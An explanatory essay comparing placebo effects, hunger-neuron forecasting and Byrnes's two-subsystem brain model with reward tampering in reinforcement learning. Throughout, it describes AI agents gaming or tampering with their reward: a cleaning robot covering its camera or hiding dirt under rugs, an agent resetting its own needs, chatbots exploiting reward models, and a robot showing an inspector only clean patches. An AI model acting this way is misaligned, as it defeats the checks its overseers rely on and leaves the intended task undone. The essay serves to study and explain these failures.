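# Can a Learning System Shape Its Own Reward Inputs? Placebo, Fear Extinction and Appetite Compared with Reward Tampering in AI

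## What does it mean for a learner to shape its own reward inputs?

Animals and many AI systems learn partly from reward, a signal that marks how well things are going and makes the behaviour that led to it more or less likely in future. The signal is useful only while it tracks the facts it stands for, such as an injury, an empty stomach or a dirty floor. Some learners can change the signal without changing those facts. Neuroscientists encounter this possibility in placebo effects, the fading of learned fear and the control of appetite. AI researchers study it as reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces reward instead of achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

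A doctor gives a patient with a sore forearm a cream that contains no drug and describes it as a strong painkiller. The patient rubs it in, and the arm hurts less. A hypothetical household robot earns points according to how clean the floor looks through a camera, and its software treats a dark picture as one with no dirt in it. After some training, the robot drapes a cloth over the lens. In both cases a signal improves while the thing it should track stays the same, since the forearm is just as inflamed and the floor just as dirty. The improvement also comes from the learner in both cases, through the patient's belief that the cream is a painkiller and the robot's act of covering the lens.

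The robot covers the lens because doing so increased its reward during training. The patient, by contrast, hasn't set out to alter anything, and people can't simply decide to believe that a cream will work. Whether a learner's internal states can affect its reward is therefore a separate question from whether learning leads it to use that ability.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The robot could vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it could cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward came from a simple sensor that counted the cells not reading as dirty, plus small hints to help it find the dirt. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, having laid two rugs and delivered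 nothing to the bin. Osei also wrote two policies by hand, one that always hid dirt and one that always tried to dispose of it. Their average sensor scores over 20 random layouts were 24.0 and 23.9, so real cleaning earned no more sensor reward than hiding the dirt.

### From the world to the reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, the part of the system that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. They also point out that rewarding such a robot for reducing visible clutter could lead it to hide things under tables.

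In the standard textbook account (Sutton and Barto 2018, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*), the reward is a number that the agent receives at each time step, and the agent tries to maximize the long-run total. The reward function is the rule that turns certain inputs into that number. It is "hand-coded" if designers wrote it, or genes built it into an animal, so the learner did not have to acquire it.

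A value function is a learned prediction of how much reward is still to come. A chess program may get its reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its value function can rate a position as promising long before then. People easily confuse value with reward, since both are numbers and both correspond loosely to liking something. Learning corrects an overly optimistic value function by comparing its predictions with later rewards, so it has no way to correct the reward itself if that is wrong.

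The agent may also have a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what its actions will cause. A world model can represent that a stove is hot without marking this as good or bad.

These pieces form a chain:

world → sensor → interpretation → reward function → reward → learning

The part up to the reward can be written as r = F(I(S(w))), where w is the state of the world, S converts that state into the sensor's output, I is the interpretation of that output, F is the reward function and r is the reward. Simple agents have no separate interpretation step. Osei's robot, for example, got its reward directly from the sensor count.

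| Link | In the cleaning robot | Interference at this point |
|---|---|---|
| World | Dirt on the floor | Hiding the dirt under a rug |
| Sensor | Camera | Covering the lens |
| Interpretation | Software that estimates which patches are dirty | Changing the estimate while the picture stays the same |
| Reward function | One point for each clean patch | Rewriting the rule |
| Reward | A number in memory | Overwriting the number |
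| Learning | An update that makes well-rewarded actions more likely | Blocking the update |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, group the middle of this table into two kinds of tampering. Reward function tampering changes F or overwrites its output. Their example starts from a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Input tampering, which they call "RF-input tampering", leaves F alone and falsifies the information that reaches it. The plainest form is sensor manipulation, such as covering a camera. An agent that distorted its own estimate of how dirty the floor was would also be tampering with the input, one link later in the chain.

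Exploiting a flawed reward model is different from reward tampering. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a learned network that scores answers roughly as people would and serves as F. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how chatbots often learn to exploit the network's imperfections and earn high scores for incoherent or undesirable text. The chatbot has not changed anything on the chain, but has found inputs on which F was already wrong. Everitt and colleagues call this "gaming" a reward function and exclude it from tampering. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) make much the same distinction because the remedies differ. A badly specified reward needs a better specification, while tampering needs an architecture in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

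Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. Osei's rug changes the floor but leaves the sensor working as built, so it is gaming by Africa and Ting's test. It also corrupts the information that the reward function gets about the dirt, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by input tampering. The word "wireheading" doesn't settle such cases, because Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward function or its output, while Africa and Ting use it for any interference with how rewards are computed or observed.

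### Which parts of the brain supply the reward?

Applying the same chain to an animal requires identifying what in its brain acts as the reward function. The most explicit recent proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which announces a revised series of posts, summarises his thesis that the brain runs some version of reinforcement learning. Its reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, is centred on the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain) and the brainstem (which joins the brain to the spinal cord).

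The division rests on a single test, which *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) explains at length. A part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its outputs initially help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. Byrnes compares such a part to a neural network with random initial weights, or to an empty flash drive. Genes still contribute a lot to it, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. By this test, the learning subsystem includes the whole cortex (with the hippocampus), the striatum and the cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is most of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

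Hardwired circuits can still change. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, and a circuit in rats raises their baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous salt shortages. Byrnes likens these circuits to a counter in a computer program. Each adjusts one or a few numbers, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) uses an example to argue that a brain needs a separate hardwired part. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is coming down, and mice have an inborn circuit that connects detecting such a shape to running away. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, it can't serve as the detector. It may or may not come to contain neurons that respond to expanding dark shapes, and the genome doesn't fix in advance which neurons those will be, so genes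 can't specify a connection from them to the escape response. The detector must therefore be in circuitry that doesn't learn from scratch. The visual system has such circuitry in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem.

Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing for this reason. The cortex can learn patterns too specific for evolution to have built in, such as the smell of one particular tree, while the brainstem can attach inborn reactions to inborn cues. Taste is also processed in two places, the cortex and the medulla, which is the lowest part of the brainstem. David Linden's book *Accidental Mind* treats the two sensory systems as a central example of clumsy evolutionary design. Byrnes disagrees and would include both in an artificial general intelligence.

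The argument also applies to abstract ideas. Debt, popularity and soy sauce are learned concepts, so the steering subsystem has no direct access to them, yet people find them highly motivating. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. No inborn circuit contains the concept "scientist", but the shame appears to come largely from inborn circuits. To explain the connection, Byrnes proposes a large set of learned circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from whatever is active in the learning subsystem. Under certain conditions, the steering subsystem can then use the prediction as an input to its fixed rules. These conditions are important in the case of hunger.

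This is one researcher's synthesis, and even the sympathetic Asterisk essay calls it "far from validated in its details". Byrnes finds it hard to tell how mainstream the learning-from-scratch hypothesis is. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a probable supporter and expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind has innate modules. Studies of newborns give the hypothesis some support. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, which argues that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But a commenter under the post pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to the orientation of edges even in animals with no visual experience. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, perhaps from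 waves of spontaneous activity in the retina that act as practice data. That might answer the objection, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test.

The neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) take up the idea in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. Their explanation is that a learning system grows by copying a few standard modules, while every inborn drive or reflex needs purpose-built cells. They describe the steering subsystem as a biological "reward function". But they credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept, so they didn't reach the same conclusion independently. And even if the data on cell types fit the idea well, they can't show that the cortex starts out useless.

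### Why learned influence is a difficulty

If Byrnes's division is roughly right, the learning subsystem produces predictions, and hardwired signals such as pain and hunger correct them. This works only if the signals are independent of the predictions. If a patient's belief that a cream works can itself reduce the pain signal, that signal is no longer an independent check on the belief. The milder pain will then strengthen the belief in the next round of learning, even though the belief helped to produce it.

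Reinforcement learning theory usually excludes this problem by definition. Sutton and Barto grant that an animal or robot presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but they treat the computation as external to the agent because it defines the agent's task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed, but it can't set them at will. An engineer can treat this as a rule about where to draw the agent's boundary, but applied to a brain it is a factual claim about wiring, which could be false, or true of one signal and false of another.

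The word "arbitrarily" allows for partial influence, and a brain probably needs some. A steering subsystem that received no learned information could not respond to the admired scientist, or to any other threat or opportunity that an animal recognises only through experience. Byrnes's theory requires learned predictions to enter the reward computation. This makes the steering subsystem less independent but lets it respond to more things, so what matters is how much the learned part of the brain influences it, and when.

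It also matters whether a changed signal belongs to the learning subsystem or to hardwired circuitry. Byrnes places the amygdala, a structure deep in each half of the brain, in the learning subsystem, grouping part of it with the cortex and part with the striatum, though popular accounts often present it as the seat of inborn fear. If that placement is correct, a rat that stops fearing a tone may only have replaced one learned prediction with another, without overriding any hardwired circuitry.

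### Changing the world and changing the reading

Most influence on reward is ordinary. Someone who eats lunch changes the inputs to hunger by getting food into the body, which is what hunger is for. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to distinguish this kind of influence from tampering. The agent pushes objects around, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post that explains their analysis, describes two routes from an action to a later reward. One runs through the positions of the diamonds and rocks, and designers want the agent to use it. The other runs through the reward function, which the agent could change to make rocks count as diamonds, for example. The formal theory of tampering covers when an agent gains by taking the unwanted route.

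Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built an artificial counterpart of hunger that offers both kinds of route. The agent has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that can rise slowly over time. The total drive is the sum of their squares, and the agent's internal reward at each step is the amount by which this drive falls. Opening a door relieves a need by changing the world. Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to zero. Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and taking this action at the outset gives the agent a reward of 0.75 while it stands still. This is input tampering, because the action changes only the needs and leaves intact the rule that reward equals the fall in drive. Metoyer separates it from "farming", in which the agent repeatedly drops a key and picks it up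 again for the relief, which is pointless but does move the key.

Chen and Macosko describe refined sugar as a short-circuit of the human drive for nutrition. On the chain, this resembles reward-model exploitation more than tampering, because the taste for sweetness still works as it evolved to, but the modern world supplies inputs it was never tuned for.

The difference between changing the world and changing the reading depends on what the sensor is for, not on physics alone. Sutton and Barto count a robot's sensors as part of its environment, so on their view putting a cloth over the lens changes the world as much as sweeping the floor does. The cloth is illegitimate because the camera is there to measure dirt. A robot's designer can say what its camera is for, but nobody specified what pain is meant to measure, and the answer affects how we classify the dummy cream. If pain measures tissue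 damage, the patient's belief has corrupted the measurement. If pain is closer to a judgement about how much protection the arm needs, based on all the information the brain has, then the news that treatment has begun is a proper input, and the only thing wrong was the doctor's false description of the cream.

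## Can the expectation of food switch off hunger?

It is easier to say what hunger should measure than what pain should, because an animal's need for food depends on physical quantities such as blood sugar and body fat. Much of hunger also comes from a small population of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after agouti-related peptide, a signalling molecule they release. Well-fed mice eat voraciously when experimenters switch these cells on, and mice stop eating when the cells are silenced or destroyed. In Byrnes's model of the brain, these cells belong to the steering subsystem.

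Until 2015, most researchers thought AgRP neurons tracked the body's energy needs by gradually adjusting their firing as fasting changed the hormones and nutrients in the blood. On this view, a mouse could quiet them only by eating.

### What the cells do when food appears

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded the cells' activity in awake mice. They gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly as firing increases, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Ten mice went without food overnight and then got a pellet of chow, their usual food. Within five minutes the glow had fallen by 37%, with roughly two-thirds of the drop in the first 20 seconds. Video showed that, on average, 96% of the drop happened before a mouse took its first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size didn't lower the activity, and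 chow had no clear effect on mice that had been eating freely. Peanut butter had a stronger effect, cutting activity by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% in mice that had been eating freely.

An optical fibre averages over many cells, so it could miss a group that behaves differently. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley, Xu and colleagues recorded individual cells through a miniature microscope on the mouse's head. When four hungry mice got chow, activity fell in 106 of 110 cells. Electrode recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* also showed changes within minutes and even seconds, so the drop isn't an artefact of the fluorescent protein.

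At least part of the response is learned. The mice in Chen's experiment reacted to chow on the very first trial, but they had eaten chow before, so that reaction could be inborn or learned. They also reacted to chocolate, which was new to them, though the reaction became more than twice as fast over four trials. Betley and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using a light and a sound lasting a fifth of a second as a cue. At first the cue slightly raised AgRP activity. After it had repeatedly been followed by liquid food, the cue alone lowered the activity, and drinking the food lowered it little further. Mice can't have evolved a response to that particular cue, so the drop is an example of top-down modulation, a change in an innate signal caused by learned expectations.

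The effect doesn't last if the mouse can't eat. Chen and colleagues put peanut butter under the cage, where fasted mice could smell it but not see or reach it. Activity fell by 12% and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. When they gave mice chow and took it away after two minutes, activity climbed back far more slowly than it had fallen, with a time constant of 258 seconds compared with 15. The rebound was smaller in mice that had 30 minutes with the food, presumably because they had eaten some of it. In Betley's recordings, a wooden block caused a brief dip that ended soon after the mouse touched the block.

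Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017), in *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, found that nutrients were necessary and sufficient for a lasting reduction in AgRP neuron activity, and that the reduction was proportional to the calories. Giving mice the satiety signals that the gut normally releases had the same effect. These later signals also train the early response to food. A single experience of a food's nutritive value was enough for its sensory properties to start quieting the neurons before its nutrients arrived. The response can also be unlearned. An article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, *The neurons that make us feel hangry*, describes how Alhadeff's team fed mice an artificially sweetened gel without calories. The gel briefly quieted the neurons at first, but the effect weakened as the mice learned that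 it contained no nutrients.

### Anticipating hunger

AgRP neuron activity can also rise before the body needs food. *Acute and circadian feedforward regulation of agouti-related peptide hunger neurons* (2024) reported that fasting activates these neurons unexpectedly fast, and that their activity has a daily rhythm that peaks when mice usually start to feed. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2025), Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues looked for the cause by taking food away at lights-out, the start of a mouse's active period. AgRP activity rose within an hour. Blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin, three hormones that signal energy balance, had not changed significantly by then.

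In a second experiment, the mice got all their food by poking their noses into a feeder, one small pellet per poke, until the experimenters stopped the deliveries. The mice poked vigorously at first, then gradually gave up. AgRP activity rose sharply after an unrewarded poke. Walker and colleagues traced the early rise to a group of excitatory cells in the paraventricular nucleus, a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus. Silencing those cells slowed the rise by nearly two hours.

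So AgRP activity resembles a forecast of the body's energy balance more than a reading of it. The sight of food doesn't switch hunger off in the everyday sense, though, since the mouse goes on to eat. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports that the size of the early drop in activity predicts how much the animal is about to eat. Chen and colleagues suggest that the drop ends the search for food once the animal has found some. A later study, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, explains that the neurons release a second signalling molecule, neuropeptide Y, whose effects continue to drive eating after their firing has dropped.

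### Is the drop a reward?

The drop is a teaching signal only if it changes what the animal predicts or does next time. Betley and colleagues tested this by controlling AgRP neurons directly. Well-fed mice ate a calorie-free flavoured gel while light activated these neurons, and later liked that flavour less. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour they had tasted while a drug silenced the neurons. In a separate test, hungry mice preferred the chamber where their neurons had been silenced, although it had never contained food. High AgRP activity therefore seems mildly unpleasant, and relief from it seems rewarding.

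In another experiment, well-fed mice could press a lever for food while light kept their AgRP neurons active throughout a two-hour session, however much they ate. In the first session they worked about as hard as hungry mice. Over 15 sessions, their pressing fell nearly to the level of fed mice without stimulation. The same stimulation still made them eat freely available food, but they would no longer work hard for food that never lowered the neurons' activity.

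Betley and colleagues also tested whether mice would learn to control the signal without eating. One group could stop the artificial activation by pressing a lever or poking their noses into a hole, and hungry mice in another group could trigger light that silenced the cells. Neither group learned to do this, although the mice had direct access to their own hunger signal and a plausible reason to use it. The signal changed only which flavours and places they preferred. The team concluded that high AgRP activity is much less aversive than an electric shock, which animals readily learn to avoid.

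Relief may be only part of what AgRP neurons contribute. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating them before a meal made mice prefer the food that followed, which suggests that they make food more attractive. Recent work on dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning, supports this. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, activating AgRP neurons in five fed mice raised their success on food trials from 22% to 65% and strengthened the response of dopamine neurons to food cues. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* found that AgRP neurons boost dopamine release in response to food but don't raise its background level. Hunger could both be unpleasant and make food more rewarding. If the second effect is large, AgRP activity is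 better described as a reward input, which helps set the reward for eating, than as a negative reward.

### How could a learned forecast reach a hardwired cell?

Byrnes has proposed a circuit that lets a learned prediction influence an innate signal without fully controlling it. His example is digestive enzymes, which an animal should start to produce shortly before it eats. A learned predictor, one of his Thought Assessors, uses the "context" (everything the animal is currently sensing, doing and planning) to estimate how much enzyme the body will need. The hardwired part of the circuit sends the signal to produce the enzymes.

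1. The predictor produces an estimate, p.
2. Normally the hardwired circuit passes the estimate through, so the order, y, equals p. The same order returns to the predictor as the correct answer for that moment.
3. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the hardwired circuit ignores p and orders more.
4. If orders have gone out for a long time and no food has arrived, the circuit ignores p and stops production.

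Steps 3 and 4 are overrides. They matter because of how the predictor learns. After each comparison it adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

new p = p + α(y − p)

Suppose a worm-like creature digs in the seabed for ten minutes while nothing around it changes. In Byrnes's example the predictor looks about 0.3 seconds ahead, so ten minutes allows some 2,000 successive comparisons. In each one y is p fed back, so the error is zero and the estimate stays the same. A bad estimate could persist indefinitely this way. Then the hardwired circuit stops the enzymes and sets y to 0. If p was 0.8 and α is 0.1, the estimate for this context drops to 0.72, and more such overrides would push it lower. Digging that ends in a meal corrects the estimate upward. The estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance, which is where it should be if the overrides are right.

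When the context changes, the predictor can learn between overrides. Suppose the worm smells food and the estimate rises. The new estimate serves as the target for the one just before it, so the predictor learns to raise its estimate a little earlier next time. Machine learning uses a closely related method, temporal difference learning, to train value functions. The information must still ultimately come from overrides, because estimates that only correct one another are never checked against what actually happens.

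Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain motivation. Someone who is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmth on the stairs, but they keep thinking about the sweater, and the hardwired circuit passes through that thought's learned appeal until they feel the warmth. He also applies the circuit to exposure therapy for a fear of heights.

### Does the circuit fit the AgRP data?

The broad pattern fits well with a hardwired circuit passing on a forecast. A learned cue lowers AgRP activity before any food reaches the stomach, but the activity returns unless calories follow. With the sweetened gel, the forecast gradually lost its effect after repeatedly proving wrong, as a learned forecast should.

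The anatomy is also compatible with Byrnes's theory. Kuang, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory inputs to appetite neurons in the hypothalamus*, infected AgRP neurons in mice with a virus that spreads backwards from cell to cell. After three days the virus had not reached the olfactory cortex, which processes smells, but after four it had reached three of the cortex's eleven areas, which are probably two connections away from the AgRP neurons. The theory requires an indirect route like this, since the cortex supplies the context and a predictor elsewhere turns it into an estimate. Byrnes places many of these predictors in the striatum, and the virus had reached one part of it, the nucleus accumbens, by day three. But most of the nearby regions it reached were in the hypothalamus, and a map of connections can't show which region carries the estimate or what happens to it on the way.

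Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal cortex-to-hypothalamic outputs orchestrate cue-potentiated palatable food consumption via AMPKβ2 signaling*, studied a different cortical region, the prelimbic cortex. Its neurons changed as mice learned which surroundings went with a high-fat diet, and their activity predicted how long the mice would eat. This supports the idea that the cortex influences eating through the hypothalamus, though not necessarily through AgRP neurons.

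Evidence for the override is harder to find. When Chen and colleagues took the chow away, they also changed the context, and a predictor that detected the loss would have revised its forecast without a hardwired circuit. The hidden peanut butter is a better test because its smell remained. AgRP activity still returned to its starting level, as it should if an override acts when the expected food doesn't come. But the recordings can't rule out that the mice simply got used to the smell.

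In Walker's study, the paraventricular cells that drive the early rise look like part of a hardwired "no food has come" circuit, and they are in the right region for one. Early in the fast, they became active only after an unrewarded poke. Later they became active before the mouse poked, apparently because it already expected to get nothing. If so, the signal that corrects one forecast depends partly on another forecast. Byrnes's scheme allows this, because its hardwired circuits can draw on many learned predictions at once, but the correction would be less independent than the enzyme example suggests.

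The data also suggest that bodily state and expectation act on AgRP neurons together, rather than a switch selecting one or the other. In Chen's experiments, an injection of ghrelin, which activates these neurons, raised their activity by 71%, and the sight of chow then reversed much of the increase. No experiment has located the switch or shown that the predictor receives an error signal only at overrides. One way to test the theory would be to give a mouse a wooden block and artificially keep its AgRP neurons quiet afterwards. If the mouse normally learns from the return of activity that wood isn't food, the cells should go on responding to the block for longer than usual.

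### What does looking at food earn?

If a fall in AgRP activity is rewarding and the sight of food causes one, it seems that a hungry animal could profit from staring at food it can't have. Whether it profits depends on how the reward rule treats the later rise. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a rule for animals that must keep bodily quantities such as glucose and temperature near a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points:

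D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the current level of each quantity, h* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward at each step is the fall in drive, r = D(before) − D(after), so a rise in drive gives a negative reward as large as the positive reward for an equal fall. Metoyer's agent with its three artificial needs followed a rule of this form.

Keramati and Gutkin define the drive by the state of the body, although they use taste as a proxy for the slower effects of digestion. If we treat AgRP activity as the drive, the drive also depends on food the animal has only seen. Suppose a hungry mouse has a drive of 100 units, and either seeing a certain meal or absorbing it lowers the drive to 70.

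| Episode | Reward at the sight of food | Reward afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse sees the meal, then loses it | 100 − 70 = 30 | 70 − 100 = −30 | 0 |
| The mouse sees the meal and eats it | 100 − 70 = 30 | 70 − 70 = 0 | 30 |
| The meal enters through a stomach tube, unseen | 0 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 30 |

Looking at food without eating it gives no net reward. Expecting a real meal moves its reward earlier but doesn't increase it. If the expectation is false, an equal loss cancels that early reward when the expectation ends.

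Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version of this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping, and the agent may then collect the extras instead of finishing the task. One of their examples is a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal but paid no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their remedy is to assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to calculate the extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as

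F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With this formula, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel when the extra rewards are added up. This leaves only the starting potential and a final term that approaches zero as the agent continues. The extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can't change which behaviour is best, even if the potentials are badly chosen.

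For the mouse, let the potential be 30 while it expects the meal and 0 otherwise. Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping formula gives the same +30 and −30 as the first row of the table. With discounting, the simple drive rule and the shaping formula give different totals. If γ is 0.99 and the food disappears ten steps after it came into view, the simple rule gives 30 at the start, but the later loss of 30 is discounted to 27.1, so the mouse gains 2.9 by looking. The shaping formula gives 29.7 at the sight of food, then takes away 0.3 at each of the nine steps of waiting and 30 at the end, for a discounted total of exactly zero.

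Keramati and Gutkin had a good reason to leave γ out of the reward itself. With discounting, their rule rewards the animal for time spent close to its set points, and they proved that maximising this reward is the same as minimising the discounted drive. The reward of 2.9 is justified if the body really was better off during those ten steps, but if only the animal's expectation changed, the animal gets a small reward for being wrong. Chen's recordings suggest that a mouse could be rewarded for a false expectation in this way, since AgRP activity falls in seconds but takes minutes to return.

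Byrnes's circuit avoids the problem differently. In the version he favours, the predictor estimates the next override instead of adding up all future rewards, so a run of optimistic estimates doesn't accumulate. Once the mouse has learned that this food always disappears, the sight of it predicts only disappointment.

### Early credit and later settlement

An AI system could work on the same principle. A cleaning robot might receive a reward as soon as its world model predicts that a patch of floor will be clean, and keep it only if a later inspection, which the robot can't influence, finds the patch clean. The robot would then get useful feedback before the inspection. This would be a form of belief-based reward, which depends on the agent's estimate of the world instead of on raw sensor readings.

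The arrangement fails if nothing later cancels the early reward for expecting food. In the mouse example, suppose the episode ends after ten steps while the mouse still expects the meal. The mouse then keeps a discounted reward of 27.1 for food it never ate. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential of every final state to zero, which cancels the early reward when the episode ends. A robot that runs indefinitely needs reliable inspections, because otherwise it can gain reward by making optimistic predictions about patches that nobody checks.

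The nutrient signal that confirms or corrects the forecast can also be too weak. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports, as its title indicates, that the neurons respond less to a nutrient that would normally quiet them. The body would then be less able to correct a forecast about fatty food. None of these experiments shows that an eating disorder begins this way, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the circuit linking sensory cues to nutrition might help researchers study the harmful food associations that develop in some eating disorders.

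Finally, the learner may gain influence over the measurement. Metoyer's agent kept its reward for resetting its own needs because no independent reading corrected them. A cleaning robot that could choose which patches of floor the inspector sees would be in much the same position. It could predict a clean floor, collect the credit, and then show the inspector only clean patches.

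## Does a placebo change the pain signal or the judgement of it?

When a mouse expects a meal, the later arrival or absence of calories tests that expectation. When a person rubs a dummy painkiller into a sore forearm, the nerves there keep firing, which tests the expectation of relief immediately. But this test works only if the expectation doesn't change the incoming signal. Scientists call the detection and relaying of harmful stimuli nociception, and use "pain" for the experience, which also includes how bad the sensation seems and what it means. A placebo could weaken nociception itself, or leave it unchanged and alter the evaluation.

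A placebo might also change only what patients say about their pain. Wager and Atlas (2015) point out in *The neuroscience of placebo effects* that patients may report less pain because they compare it with a different reference point, or because they want to please the experimenter. Pain ratings alone can't rule this out, so researchers have looked for the effect in the nervous system.

### The route down to the spinal cord

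Signals from the skin pass to new neurons in the spinal cord before they travel up to the brain, and the brain can change them at this first relay. Parts of the frontal cortex connect to the periaqueductal grey (PAG) in the midbrain. The PAG connects to the rostral ventromedial medulla, lower in the brainstem, and neurons from there run down to the spinal cord, where they can strengthen or weaken the incoming signal. In Byrnes's terms, the route starts in the learning subsystem and passes through the steering subsystem, so a learned expectation could change an innate signal by this route. The lower part of the route can work without the cortex. Wager and Atlas note that some forms of stress relieve pain even in animals without a working cerebrum.

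The oldest evidence that placebos use this machinery comes from naloxone, a drug that blocks the receptors for opioids, including those the body makes. According to *Placebo Effects in Neurological Diseases*, Levine and colleagues discovered in 1978 that naloxone blocks placebo pain relief. *Placebo, nocebo*, a later review, describes the block as partial. Reporting less pain just to be polite to the experimenter is unlikely to depend on opioid receptors, so at least some of the relief is real. But placebos also trigger opioid release in the cortex and the nucleus accumbens, so the naloxone result doesn't show that the signal changes in the spinal cord.

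A few studies have examined the spinal cord directly. Wager and Atlas cite experiments in which placebo treatment reduced spinal responses to painful stimulation, and others in which warnings of worse pain increased them. *Cortico-midbrain-spinal mechanisms underlying placebo analgesia* reports brain and spinal cord scans of the same people. The strength of coupling between the PAG and a segment of the cord in the neck statistically accounted for part of the link between expected and felt pain. This fits a signal descending from the brain to the cord, but correlated activity can't show which region drives the other.

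### Training animals to expect relief

In animals, researchers can switch parts of the neural route on and off. In *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief* (Chen, Niehaus and colleagues, 2024), mice explored two connected chambers for three days, with both floors at a comfortable 30 °C. For the next three days, each mouse started in a chamber with its floor at a painful 48 °C and could escape to the other, still at 30 °C. On the seventh day, both floors were at 48 °C. The trained mice still preferred the second chamber, and after crossing into it they took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds.

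Naloxone given on the test day abolished the pain relief. It did not significantly change how much time the mice spent in the second chamber or how soon they went back, so they apparently still expected relief.

The team traced the effect to neurons that run from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, to the pontine nucleus, a relay to the cerebellum with no previously established role in pain. These neurons became more active as a trained mouse crossed between the chambers, then less active in the second chamber. Their activity was low by the last crossing, when the mouse had had time to learn that the floor was hot. Heat and pressure alone had no significant overall effect on the neurons, which suggests that the neurons signal expected relief rather than pain.

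Chen and Niehaus's team then used light to silence or activate the pathway. Silencing it as trained mice entered the second chamber removed much of their relief. Untrained mice pulled their paws away from a hot plate sooner when the pathway was silenced and left them there longer when it was activated. The pathway can therefore change responses to pain without any training.

The effect only partly resembles that of a dummy cream. Outside the apparatus, the trained mice were as sensitive to pain as other mice. When the researchers closed the opening and confined trained mice to one chamber, which chamber they were in made no difference. The relief seems to have depended on making the crossing, so it may come more from the act of escaping than from a belief about the second chamber. The experiment also doesn't establish how the cerebellum affects pain, though the team suggests it may act through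 the PAG.

*Top-down control of the descending pain modulatory system drives placebo analgesia* (Livrizzi et al., 2026) describes a procedure closer to medical practice, a human placebo protocol adapted for mice. The mice learned to associate a set of cues with morphine and later got an injection of saline instead (Metko, *How Do Pain Pathways Drive the Placebo Effect?*). The saline reduced both nociception and the emotional and motivational behaviour that pain causes. The effect depended on input to the PAG from the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices, and on PAG neurons that are also necessary for morphine to work. After training, a painful stimulus released more of the animal's own opioids in the PAG.

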